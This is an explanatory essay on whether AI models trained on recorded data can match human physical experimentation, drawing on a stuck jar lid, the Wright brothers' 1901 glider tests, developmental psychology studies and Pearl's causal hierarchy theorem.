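# Physical experiment in human problem solving, and whether AI trained on digital data can match it

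## What does it mean to ask whether digital training can replace physical experiment?

In everyday problem solving and in science, physical experiment means acting on a thing, seeing what happens and correcting one's idea of how the thing works. Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn mostly from text, images and video that people have already recorded, and from practice inside computer programs. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can acquire the same ability, and about whether a sufficiently intelligent one would still need new experiments. They also use the same words for different things. The example of a stuck jar lid introduces the main terms.

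### A stuck jar lid

A cook twists the lid of a jar and it does not turn. Her hand slid on the metal, so she blames her grip and wraps a rubber band around the lid, a trick from the Museum of Science's *Open Tight Jar Lids with Science* (2024). Her hand now holds firmly but the lid still does not move, so grip cannot be the whole problem. She remembers that manufacturers seal food under a partial vacuum, and she levers up the rim with a bottle opener to let air in. If the lid stays stuck, she needs another explanation. Perhaps someone opened the jar last month and jam has dried in the thread, a cause listed in Chowhound's *10 Surefire Ways To Open A Stuck Jar*.

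Many people would have tried hot water first, which works for more than one reason. The physicist Nave calculates in *Thermal Expansion* that a steel lid 7 cm across widens by about 0.0036 cm when warmed from 20°C to 60°C (7 cm × 0.000013 per degree × 40 degrees). Steel expands only about 1.4 times as much as glass, so heating the lid and jar equally would open a gap of little more than 0.001 cm. But steel conducts heat over 60 times better than glass, so a stream aimed at the centre of the lid warms the metal well before the glass. Hot water also loosens dried jam. So the cook who uses it may open her jar without finding out why it was stuck, whereas using the bottle opener gives her evidence about the vacuum whether or not the lid comes off.

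Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, described good experiments similarly in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Fridman, in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He said a well-chosen experiment splits the possible hypotheses in two, so the researcher learns about as much from failure as from success.

The cook's idea of the jar is a small world model, which is a learner's internal account of what exists in an environment and what follows from each action. Levering up the rim is an intervention, which means setting a variable oneself and observing the result, whereas noticing over the years that jars from the fridge stick more often would be watching a variable change. The lid staying put under a firm grip is an anomaly, an observation that should not occur if her current model is correct. Dropping the idea that her grip was at fault, because the evidence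 contradicts it, is a belief revision.

AI researchers have not agreed on a definition of a world model, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory notes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). The team proposes its own definition, roughly a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next, built with finite computing power. Other groups reserve the term for programs that generate video. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robots that handle objects, finds that the rival definitions share a core idea of an internal representation of how an environment behaves and what actions do to it. Including actions matters because a model that only predicts which things occur together may predict that fridge jars stick but not what a bottle opener would do.

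The Shanghai team also gives the formal version, which robotics and reinforcement learning both use. The environment is in some state *s* that the learner cannot see directly. The learner takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the learner receives an observation *o* that depends on the new state but reveals only part of it. Because the state is hidden, the learner needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and a rule for updating it after each observation.

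Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cook thinks there is a 70% chance that the vacuum is keeping the lid stuck and a 30% chance that dried jam is. She expects a 10% chance that the lid will stay stuck after she breaks the seal if the vacuum was the cause, and a 90% chance if jam was. She breaks the seal, and the lid stays stuck. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the chance that the vacuum was the cause falls to (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21%.

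The arithmetic covers only causes she has already thought of. If dried jam had never occurred to her, this kind of update would not have added it to the list. Shifting confidence between known explanations and finding a new one are therefore rather different parts of belief revision.

### How current AI models learn

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, and many of them now also take in images and sound. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of recorded data. For text, the task is to predict the next fragment of a passage. When a prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its parameters, or weights) to make the same error less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts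 the scale at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model trained on many pages of household advice can sensibly complete the sentence "the lid will not turn, so try" without ever having tried to open a lid.

The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and the training program makes the actions that earned reward more likely. Sometimes the score comes from people's preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often score the attempt automatically by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the code. Developers have used this stage to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models may abandon one approach halfway through and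 start on another.

Once training ends, a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can still adapt to what it receives during use, which researchers call in-context learning. If the cook types that the rubber band did nothing, the model can take that into account in its next answer and suggest breaking the seal. The parameters keep no trace of the conversation unless the developer later trains on the transcript.

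The last piece is the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a working procedure. Some authors call it a scaffold. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, describes an agent as a loop that calls the model repeatedly inside an environment and feeds the results back to it. According to the United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, the harness also lets a model keep track of its state over a long task. A harness can thus save a note that the rubber band failed and show it to the model a week later, without changing the model's parameters.

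So a machine's "change of mind" may be stored in its parameters, in the text of one conversation or in a file of notes. People who disagree about machine learning from experience sometimes have different ones in mind. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (*Richard Sutton*). Sutton held that a language model makes no real prediction about what the world will do next, since an unexpected event does not change the model. Patel answered that models do change course within a conversation, for instance when they notice that they have set up a mathematics problem wrongly. Patel's example counts as belief revision as defined above, but the change does not last beyond the conversation, and Sutton wants learning that does.

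### Four meanings of "trained only on digital data"

In its narrowest sense, digital training means training only on recorded text, images, video and measurements that other people made and the learner cannot influence. In remarks reported by NUS News, Sutton contrasts this with experience, which he defines as the data one gets by interacting with the world. Recorded data can still be rich in physical content. A collection of laboratory papers contains the results of thousands of interventions, and the Shanghai team argues that ordinary internet video carries a great deal of implicit physics, such as the fact that objects continue to exist when hidden. But other people chose every recorded intervention, and the learner cannot request one that nobody made.

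Most leading language models no longer fit that description, because developers also train them by trial and error in code, games or simulators. A simulator is a program that computes what happens after each action, using rules supplied by its developers or its training data. In this kind of training the model intervenes and meets failure, but what it intervenes on varies. When it writes software, it works on the real object, so a program that crashes in training would crash for a customer too. A simulated jar is only a stand-in for a real one. If its developers wrote no rule for dried jam, the model will never encounter a lid stuck by jam, however long it practices. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed make this point more generally in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator,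 so a learner must keep correcting its approximations.

It is less obvious whether recordings of physical action should count as digital data. A robot arm that unscrews lids can log its joint angles, the forces on its fingers and the view from its camera, and a glove or a head-mounted camera can record similar data from a person. The resulting files are digital, but they come from physical action and contain details that written advice leaves out, such as how hard the fingers pressed just before the lid gave. Counting these files as "digital data" makes it much easier to show that digital data suffice. Such recordings are also scarce. The Shanghai team contends that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalise in the physical world, and it does not expect any fleet of machines to record object handling on the scale of the internet in the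 foreseeable future.

Whether a system is experimenting also depends on who chose the actions. A robot that chooses its next movement and learns from a log of the result is experimenting on the physical world, even though the log is digital, whereas a model trained on another operator's logs is learning from recorded data, however rich.

Finally, the phrase can describe a system that is trained on digital data but has access to instruments or a robot during use. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a powerful AI that has no body but can operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to run. AI-run laboratories already work along these lines. "Trained only on digital data" then describes the system's training but little of the evidence available to it, because new physical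 results reach it through the harness and it can respond to them in context. The Shanghai team gives a reason to want such access: physical systems keep changing, and the rare faults that matter most may never have appeared in any fixed collection of data.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that an AI cannot replace experiments because it has only ever seen data can mean any of three things. Each needs different evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

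One claim, about knowledge, is that a system with only digital training cannot learn how the world works. Sutton makes this claim about models trained on human text, which he thinks learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, the philosopher Alessandra Buccella makes the related argument that AI models have no direct contact with the world and depend on the version of it that human scientists prepare for them. Hassabis would deny the claim. In a conversation published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he conjectures that ordinary computers might in the limit learn or simulate most natural systems. The Decoder also reports his view that Google's video model Veo 3 already captures some of the real structure of the physical world. An intermediate position is that a system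 might learn a good deal of physics from records but still lack whatever no one recorded.

Another claim is that such a system cannot learn the habit of testing its ideas and giving them up when they fail. A model without this habit could describe vacuum seals, thermal expansion and dried jam correctly, yet keep recommending that the cook break the seal after being told that this had no effect. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues affirm the claim as a description of the agents they tested, which ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. They do not say that the failing is permanent, and they call for developers to train reasoning itself. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) supports a narrower version, in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude models notice that evidence has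 gone missing but often keep their answer anyway. Patel's example of models that change approach in context counts against the claim, as does *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (July 2026), which describes agents that reversed some of their initial beliefs while following an explicit procedure for testing hypotheses.

The remaining claim is that even a system with both the knowledge and the habit must wait for physical results. If a perfect reasoner has two possible explanations for a stuck lid and no observation that distinguishes them, it has to touch the jar. Amodei accepts this claim even for AI more capable than any human expert, because cells and animals run at their own speed, experiments often have to be done in sequence, and more intelligence may not help where data are missing. He rejects the conclusion that intelligence would therefore add little, since a more capable experimenter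 might find faster methods or need fewer trials. Some of his critics argue that no one can be confident these bottlenecks would constrain a much more capable system. Someone who expected simulation to become accurate enough to replace physical experiments would also have reason to reject the claim.

How much each claim matters depends on the kind of digital training. Connecting a model to a laboratory largely addresses the worry about knowledge, because the system can then collect observations that nobody has recorded. The connection doesn't by itself create the habit of taking contrary results into account, since a system that ignores them in a text file can also ignore them from an instrument. Waiting for experimental results becomes an issue only once the model is connected to an instrument.

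## How do people revise a model when the physical world contradicts it?

The cook with the stuck jar had only a few possible causes to consider and could test each in seconds. With a more complicated machine, one prediction rests on many assumptions, and its failure does not show which of them was wrong. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics in 1906. Wilbur and Orville Wright had met the same problem five years earlier on the coast of North Carolina, when their second glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur recorded what the brothers suspected and why in a lecture and in letters, which let a reader follow their changes of mind almost week by week. Psychologists have since watched people revise their ideas under more controlled conditions, from babies with toy cars to biologists in their weekly meetings.

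### The Wright brothers' missing lift

The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* gives the formula that the brothers used to decide how large a wing they needed:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S is the area of the wings in square feet and V is the speed of the wind over them in miles per hour. The number k, which engineers called Smeaton's coefficient, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that faces a wind of one mile per hour. Its accepted value of 0.005 came from John Smeaton, an 18th-century English engineer who worked on windmills. C, the lift coefficient, is the wing's lift divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind, so a C of 0.5 means the lift is half that force. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Wrights took their values of C from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German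 who made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896.

*Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901) gives the figures needed to check the calculation. The 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, Lilienthal's coefficient at an angle of 3° was 0.545, and the brothers expected a 17-mile-per-hour wind to hold the glider up at that angle. The formula gives 0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545, or about 243 pounds, close to the 240 pounds that the glider and pilot weighed together. But the same wind would not support even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. Wright put the real lift at "scarcely one-third" of the calculated amount, which would be about 80 pounds.

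The 1900 glider had also produced too little lift, and the brothers had thought of three possible reasons: the wings were too flat, the cloth leaked air, or Lilienthal's table was wrong. The curve of the 1900 wings was only 1/22 as deep as the wing was wide from front to back, compared with 1/12 for Lilienthal's. The brothers gave the 1901 wings a curve of 1/12, but the lift was still far too low. They also built two small test surfaces, made one airtight, and found no difference between them. Of their three explanations, only an error in Lilienthal's table remained, but they had not considered that k might be wrong.

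According to NASA, published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, partly because air flows unsteadily past a flat plate and a wind of one mile per hour is hard to measure. The brothers concluded from their kite and glider tests that a value near 0.0033 fitted better. NASA calculates almost the same value, 0.00327, from the modern drag equation.

The corrected value of k is 0.66 times the old one. Putting it into the formula lowers the predicted lift from 243 pounds to 160, which is still about twice what the glider produced. Other errors had to account for the rest of the gap, and the obvious place to look was C.

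NASA's *1901 Bicycle Tests* explains how the Wright brothers tested Lilienthal's table. They mounted a freely turning wheel on its side at the front of a bicycle, attached a small model wing and a small flat plate to it, and rode through Dayton, Ohio, to make a wind. The wing's lift pushed the wheel one way and the force on the plate pushed it the other. The brothers used the table to calculate where the two should balance.

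The Wright brothers' balance test could check C, the coefficient in Lilienthal's table, without knowing Smeaton's coefficient, k, or the wind speed, V. The force on the wing is k × V² times its area times C, and the force on the plate is k × V² times its own area, so k and V² cancel when the two forces are compared. A failure to balance therefore could not have come from Smeaton's coefficient, although the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* claims that either it or Lilienthal's table could have been the cause.

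The model wing lifted much less than the table implied. But the brothers could not control conditions well on a moving bicycle, so they built a wind tunnel, a long box with a fan at one end and a glass cover. Inside, they again balanced a wing against a flat plate, this time on pivoting arms. The angle of the arms showed the lift as a fraction of the force on the plate.

Wilbur Wright told a society of engineers that Lilienthal's table was wrong, but less than a month later the first tunnel results had changed his mind. Wright (1901), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, told the engineer Chanute on 16 October that Lilienthal was "very much nearer the truth" than the brothers had supposed. The results in the letter may also explain some of the missing lift. At 5°, a shape he calls Plin's curve gave only about 0.66 of the lift of a regular curve, and when he used its figures with a k of 0.0033,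 the calculated lift agreed well with the measurements at Kitty Hawk. He doesn't describe the shape, but it lifted almost normally when he turned it back to front, so the bend was probably close to the leading edge. The 1901 glider's wings also curved abruptly at the front. Correcting for both the shape and k, each by a factor of 0.66, lowers the predicted lift to about 106 pounds, which is much closer to what the glider lifted.

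Lilienthal's table also described a wing with a different aspect ratio (the ratio of length to width) from the glider's. A long, narrow wing lifts better than a short, wide one of the same area. According to the Commission, the brothers applied Lilienthal's figures without correcting for this difference. By mid-December they had tested 38 model wings in a larger tunnel and were surprised to find the table largely correct. NASA adds that in the detailed tests they changed only one feature at a time, so that they could tell what each one did.

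Wilbur's own explanation was more complicated. When he revised his lecture for print in December, he still judged Lilienthal's figure at 3° to be nearly 50% too high. He also blamed a wind gauge that read almost 15% too fast, a k that was at least 20% too high, and the loss of lift from stacking one wing above the other. Correcting the table, the gauge and k would together cut the prediction to about 40% of its original value, before any loss from stacking the wings. The October letter divides the shortfall differently, but by either account the missing lift came from several moderate errors multiplied together.

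Writers still argue about who was at fault. *The Wrong Wright Story Series #3* (Bullmer, 2022) and the earlier articles in that series attack the standard account, especially the version by the Smithsonian historian Peter Jakab. Bullmer, an aircraft engineer who writes on an aviation history blog, argues that Lilienthal's data were sound and that the Wrights lost lift by choosing poor wing shapes, which they then abandoned for shapes like Lilienthal's. He also credits two of the Wrights' visitors, Chanute and George Spratt, with the idea of the tunnel and the design of its balance. The October letter supports him on the wing shape. His denial that the brothers used 0.005 for both gliders is less convincing, because Wright's figures for 1901 yield 240 pounds only with that value.

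Bullmer adds that the brothers could have learned about aspect ratio years earlier by reading. Reading could also have taught them to trust Lilienthal's table, since Chanute (1900), in *Octave Chanute to Wilber Wright*, had already told Wilbur that Chanute's own model tests agreed closely with its coefficients. But published values of k differed by almost a factor of two, and as far as Wright knew, nobody had measured the lift of a full-size machine. The brothers had both good and bad information, and they used experiments, in part, to tell which was which.

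### A control fault on the same glider

The glider was also hard to control. On its first trial, on 27 July, it dived into the ground after a few yards. The pilot lay a little further back on each attempt, until he was nearly a foot behind the planned position. The glider then flew just over 300 feet, rising and dipping. The pilot had to use the full power of the front rudder (a small horizontal surface that tilted the machine up or down), though a quarter of that had been enough in 1900.

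The brothers had designed the front rudder on the assumption that the centre of pressure, the point at which the lift on a wing effectively acts, kept moving forward as the wing met the wind at a smaller angle. While they were building the machine, Spratt and another visitor, Edward Huffaker, had suggested that on their curved wing the centre of pressure would at some point start moving backward. The Wrights thought they had guarded against this. After the bad glides, Wilbur admitted that such a reversal explained everything they had seen, but the brothers were still reluctant to believe it and spent several days undecided.

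The Wright brothers discovered how the centre of pressure moved on their glider's wing while testing something else. They had taken off the upper wing and were flying it alone as a kite to see at what angle winds of different strengths would support it. In a light wind it flew at a steep angle and pulled upward on its cord. In a stronger wind it flew flatter and pulled almost horizontally. In a still stronger wind it pulled hard downward. If the centre of pressure had kept moving forward as the angle decreased, the front edge would have continued to lift, so the downward pull meant that the centre of pressure had moved behind the wing's centre of gravity. The brothers wired down the ribs to flatten the wing's curve. The glider then responded to small movements of the rudder, and within a few trials they had flown 366 feet and then 389.

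### Searching hypotheses and experiments together

Psychologists can watch this kind of reasoning more closely when they know the right answer and can record every trial. *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) describes three studies. In the first, 20 Carnegie Mellon University students learned to program BigTrak, a toy tank with a keypad. They entered instructions such as forward 1, fire 1 or right 15, and the tank carried them out. The experimenter then pointed to a key labelled RPT, for "repeat", which took a number, and asked each student to find out how it worked.

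RPT followed by a number N repeats the last N instructions once. None of the students guessed this rule at the start. Seventeen assumed N was the number of repetitions, probably because the number after most other keys set how many times the tank did something.

Many programs that a beginner would naturally try are useless for finding the rule. If a student enters forward 1 and then RPT 1, for example, the tank does what nearly every plausible rule predicts. A better program is forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 2. The tank would go through all three steps twice more if the 2 meant repeating the whole program twice, or turn twice more if it meant repeating the last step twice. In fact, the tank fires once more and then turns once more. Of the eight rules that at least two students proposed, only the correct one predicts this.

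Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule, after about 20 minutes and 18 programs on average. Thirteen switched to the right kind of rule by experimenting. They gave up on their early ideas, ran programs without any stated hypothesis, and eventually happened on one that showed them what was being repeated. The other seven worked it out from results they already had. They had seen the tank sometimes repeat one step and sometimes the whole program, so they reasoned that the amount repeated had to vary and that N might set it.

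Dunbar and Klahr describe discovery as a search through both possible hypotheses and possible experiments. A result can suggest a new hypothesis, and a hypothesis can suggest which experiment to run. In their second study, ten adults listed every rule they could think of before trying the key, and five listed the correct one. All ten then solved the problem, in about six minutes on average. The five who hadn't listed the correct rule found it only after running a program like the three-step one above. The groups were small and separate, but the difference from 20 minutes suggests that thinking of several explanations before testing any saves time.

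*A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) later added two more searches, one for better ways to represent the data and one for new kinds of experiment. The Wrights were searching for a new kind of experiment when they stopped measuring whole gliders and balanced a model wing against a plate.

### What scientists do with unexpected results

BigTrak always followed its rule, so a surprising result meant that the student's idea was wrong. Scientists can't assume this, because their equipment and procedures can also fail. For *How scientists think*, Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university and recorded their weekly meetings. He chose the meetings because the scientists reasoned aloud there and often could not remember afterwards how an idea had developed.

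*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 meetings from three laboratories that co-author Dunbar had observed. The meetings covered 165 experiments with 417 results, and 223 of these, or 53%, contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists usually first blamed the method, for example the temperature at which they had grown a sample. They did this for 196 of the 223 results and considered a theoretical explanation for the other 27.

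The scientists still followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 of them appeared again. For these 84, the scientists offered 51 theoretical explanations and only 33 methodological ones, so the share of theoretical explanations rose from 12% to 61%. In interviews, they said they doubted a first surprise because experiments so often go wrong for technical reasons. It is therefore reasonable to check the equipment before changing the theory, but this habit could protect a bad theory if nobody repeated the experiment.

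The group then looked for the same pattern in 32 students, who judged whether a red pill made patients happy. The students read a believable account of how the pill might work, a neutral account, or one that gave no direct reason why it should work. They then saw the results for 40 patients, one at a time, and rated the pill from 1 to 5 after every ten. Ratings were about 2.0 points higher with strong evidence than with weak evidence when the account was believable, but only about 1.3 points higher when it gave no direct reason for an effect. The gap between these two increases was no longer statistically reliable after all 40 patients, though the sample was too small to prove that it had disappeared. Like the biologists, the students gave an unexpected pattern more weight as it repeated.

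Historical cases suggest there is no single best time to take an anomaly seriously. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn cite work by Kulkarni and Simon, who found that some famous scientists made important discoveries by pursuing surprising results. They also cite Tweney, who argued that the physicist Michael Faraday did well by looking for evidence for a new idea before trying to refute it.

### Surprise in infants and children

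Babies take an interest in physical anomalies before they can talk. In 2015 the psychologists Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to roll through a solid wall, or a toy car that seemed to run off a ledge and stay in the air. Other babies saw similar but possible events. The babies who had seen an impossible event were better at learning that the object made a particular sound, and they spent more time exploring it when they were also offered a new toy. Those who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. This behaviour is consistent with hypothesis testing, although the babies could not say what they expected to find out.

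Preschool children also explore more when the evidence leaves a cause unclear. In a 2007 study, Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz used a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. Some children saw both levers pressed together, so they could not tell which lever worked which toy. Others saw each lever work separately. The experimenters then put a new box beside the old one and left the children to play. Children who knew how the old box worked mostly preferred the new one, as children usually do. Those who had seen the ambiguous evidence spent more time with the old box.

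Children can explain anomalies away as well. In 2012 Bonawitz, Schulz and two colleagues studied children who believed either that a lopsided block should balance at its middle or that it should balance nearer the heavy end. Children explored the block more when the way it balanced seemed to contradict their theory. If they found a magnet holding the block, they used it to explain the surprise and kept their theory. Without a magnet, they were more likely to change their predictions. The children who blamed the magnet were right about it, and they were doing much the same as the biologists who blamed the incubation temperature.

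Adults can often solve a new physical puzzle in a handful of attempts, as Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum showed in 2020 with the Virtual Tools game. Each level is a two-dimensional scene on a screen, with a goal such as getting a ball into a container. The player chooses one of three objects, places it in the scene, and watches how things move and collide under simulated gravity. If the attempt fails, the scene resets. Random choices would rarely solve a level so quickly, because each object can go in so many places.

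The three researchers proposed a model of how people solve these puzzles. The player thinks of a promising action, imagines roughly what would happen, tries it if the imagined result is good enough, and uses the actual result to choose the next attempt. The model matched people's performance well across 30 levels, and versions without one of its parts did less well. The puzzles mostly test how people use physical knowledge they already have, since the game obeys familiar physics. Other tests, including ARC-AGI-3 and AutumnBench, put people and AI models in environments whose rules they have to discover.

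### Keeping a mistaken model

Clark Chinn and William Brewer, who study how people learn science, listed seven possible responses to anomalous data in 1993. A person can ignore the data, reject them as faulty, declare them irrelevant to the theory, or put them aside to explain later. A person can also reinterpret the data to fit the theory, make a small change to the theory, or replace it. Only the last two change the theory. The Wrights' reluctance to believe that the centre of pressure moved backward falls near the start of this list, even though they were careful experimenters with a strong interest in being right.

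Any of the seven responses can be sensible. The biologists were often right to reject a first result as faulty, and a physicist who hears of a machine that creates energy from nothing has good reason to doubt the report. The list describes how people respond to contrary evidence, but whether they were justified depends on how reliable that evidence was and how well earlier evidence had supported the theory.

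Other experiments have found a clearer mistake. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores as they worked. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were invented, people who had received high scores rated their own ability higher than people who had received low scores did. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. One common explanation is that people think of reasons for a result when they first hear it, and still believe those reasons after learning that the result was false. Someone given a high score, for instance, might have remembered understanding a friend well.

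A design can keep improving even if its makers don't understand it. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues gave people a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll faster down a sloping track. Each person had five attempts and then passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels became faster along the chains, but the later people were no better than the earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be quicker. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights sit from the centre and on where its balance point lies, and most people noticed only one of these.

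In some chains, people could also pass on a written theory. The theories did not make the wheels improve any faster, and because they were usually incomplete, they narrowed what the next person tried. Derex and his colleagues conclude that technology can improve across generations as people copy successful designs, even if no one understands how the designs work. The wheel suited this process because each trial was quick and gave a clear score, whereas an unhelpful trial with a glider could kill the pilot.

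The Wrights may have benefited from the same process. Bullmer points out that in their 1906 patent they attributed lift to air meeting the underside of the wing, whereas low pressure above the wing is the main cause. On his account, they flew for years with a mistaken theory of lift. They could still use their measured tables to choose which wing to build.

### Four separate abilities

Revising a model of a physical thing takes at least four abilities: noticing that the model doesn't match what happens, finding the fault, coming up with an alternative, and choosing a test that can distinguish between explanations. A person can be good at one and poor at another.

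**Noticing a misfit** requires an expectation specific enough to be proved wrong. When the 1901 glider first flew 300 feet, the onlookers thought it was a success. The pilot knew how much rudder the older glider had needed, so he took the flight as evidence that something was badly wrong. The infants who stared at floating cars show that a simple form of this ability appears early. The ability is less dependable when the conflicting results came earlier. In Dunbar and Klahr's third study, 22 children aged about 8 to 11 tried to work out the BigTrak key. Fourteen said they were certain they had found the rule, but only two had. The others had not checked their answers against the earlier programs.

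**Locating the fault** is harder when many parts contribute to one result. The Wrights could not tell from a glider's total lift whether k, C or the wind gauge was wrong, and they made progress when they found measurements that depended on only one or two of these. The biologists located faults partly by repeating their work, since a careless mistake is less likely to happen twice. Neither method helps with a part that nobody has thought to question. The Wrights left k off their first list of possible faults, so eliminating the others led them toward blaming Lilienthal.

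**Inventing an alternative** was where adults and children differed most in the BigTrak studies. The children generally kept the idea that the number meant how many times to repeat something, and tried another version of that idea when one failed. The adults eventually dropped it and considered what else the number might do. A new idea can come from an experiment, from memory or from another person, as when Huffaker and Spratt told the Wrights about the centre of pressure. It can also come from thinking hard about other people's published results, for which Einstein is the usual example.

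Quite young children can choose a test that discriminates between possible causes when the materials are simple. In a 2011 study, Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz gave preschoolers a machine that lit up when certain beads touched it. Children who had learned that only some beads worked often pulled a joined pair apart and tried each bead separately. When the beads were stuck together, some children turned the pair on end so that only one bead touched the machine. Children who had seen every bead work had no need to test the beads separately and seldom did.

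Adults sometimes do worse than this when they like the result. Dunbar and Klahr cite a 1980 study in which Tschirgi asked people to test what had caused a good or bad outcome. After a bad outcome, people sensibly changed only the suspected cause, but after a good one they tended to keep it and change everything else. This preserves the good outcome if they are right about the cause, but it is a poor way to find out whether they are. Adults were as likely to do this as children.

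## What can an experiment show that recorded data cannot?

If two beads are stuck together and a machine lights up whenever they touch it, an observer cannot tell by watching alone which bead is responsible. The preschoolers in Cook, Goodman and Schulz's study turned the pair on end so that only one bead touched the machine. Computer scientists and statisticians have a general theory of what records alone can establish in such cases and how many interventions it takes to learn the rest. The theory matters for AI because pretraining consists of learning from records. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped found the theory, has argued that a system trained this way cannot reason about actions and experiments.

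### Confounding and causal graphs

Jars of jam from the fridge could stick more often than others even if cold had no effect on the lids. People usually put jam in the fridge after opening it, and an opened jar may have dried jam in its thread. A cook who noticed the pattern might still blame the cold. This problem is called confounding. A common cause, here opening the jar, makes two variables vary together, so their association is a misleading measure of how one affects the other.

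A causal graph is a diagram of such a situation, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here arrows run from "opened" to "fridge" and from "opened" through "dried jam" to "stuck". A missing arrow is also a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. Most of the theory covers graphs without loops, in which no variable can affect itself through a chain of others.

An intervention removes the arrows that point into the variable it sets. If the cook tosses a coin to decide which jars go in the fridge, whether a jar has been opened no longer influences whether it gets cold. If the cold jars still stick more often over many trials, the cold must be the cause. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason.

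### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what one observation suggests about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. The second, doing, covers the effects of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently, such as whether the headache would have gone without the aspirin. Seeing is written P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* among cases where *x* happened to occur, and doing is written P(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* when someone makes *x* occur.

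*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which questions at the three levels have very different answers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and no one else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of patients without it. Resistant patients who take the drug always survive, and non-resistant patients who take it always die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of non-resistant patients survive.

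In the hospital's records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if a health official gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug looks good in the records because most patients who took it were resistant.

The third level concerns particular patients. Among untreated patients, the drug would have killed about 89% of those who survived and saved only about 2% of those who died. The doctors were therefore choosing well, although giving the drug to everyone would do great harm.

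Experiments do not generally answer questions at this third level. Researchers cannot treat a group of patients and then rerun the experiment on the same people untreated, as Pearl (2018) points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Suppose that half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups of a drug trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The trial's results would be the same, but a patient who took the drug and died would have died without it in the first case and lived without it in the second.

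### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their causal hierarchy theorem that this gap between levels is normal. For almost any system of causes, even complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost any" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception.

For every system, another exists that would produce identical records but respond differently to some intervention, so records alone can never show how a system would respond to every intervention. In the proof, when the variables are related, the second system has no causal links between them, and a single hidden cause drives them all. This hidden cause can reproduce any pattern in the records, but setting one variable has no effect on the others.

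The theorem covers systems with no causal loops and a finite number of observed variables, each with a finite number of possible values. It makes no assumption about how strong the effects are or what form they take. It applies even to someone who knows the exact probability of every combination of observations, and neither more data nor more computing power would help that person.

A learner can still learn about causes from records, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but the theorem shows that the learner needs something besides the records. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to assume that the true system belongs to a narrower class, so that fewer candidate systems fit the data.

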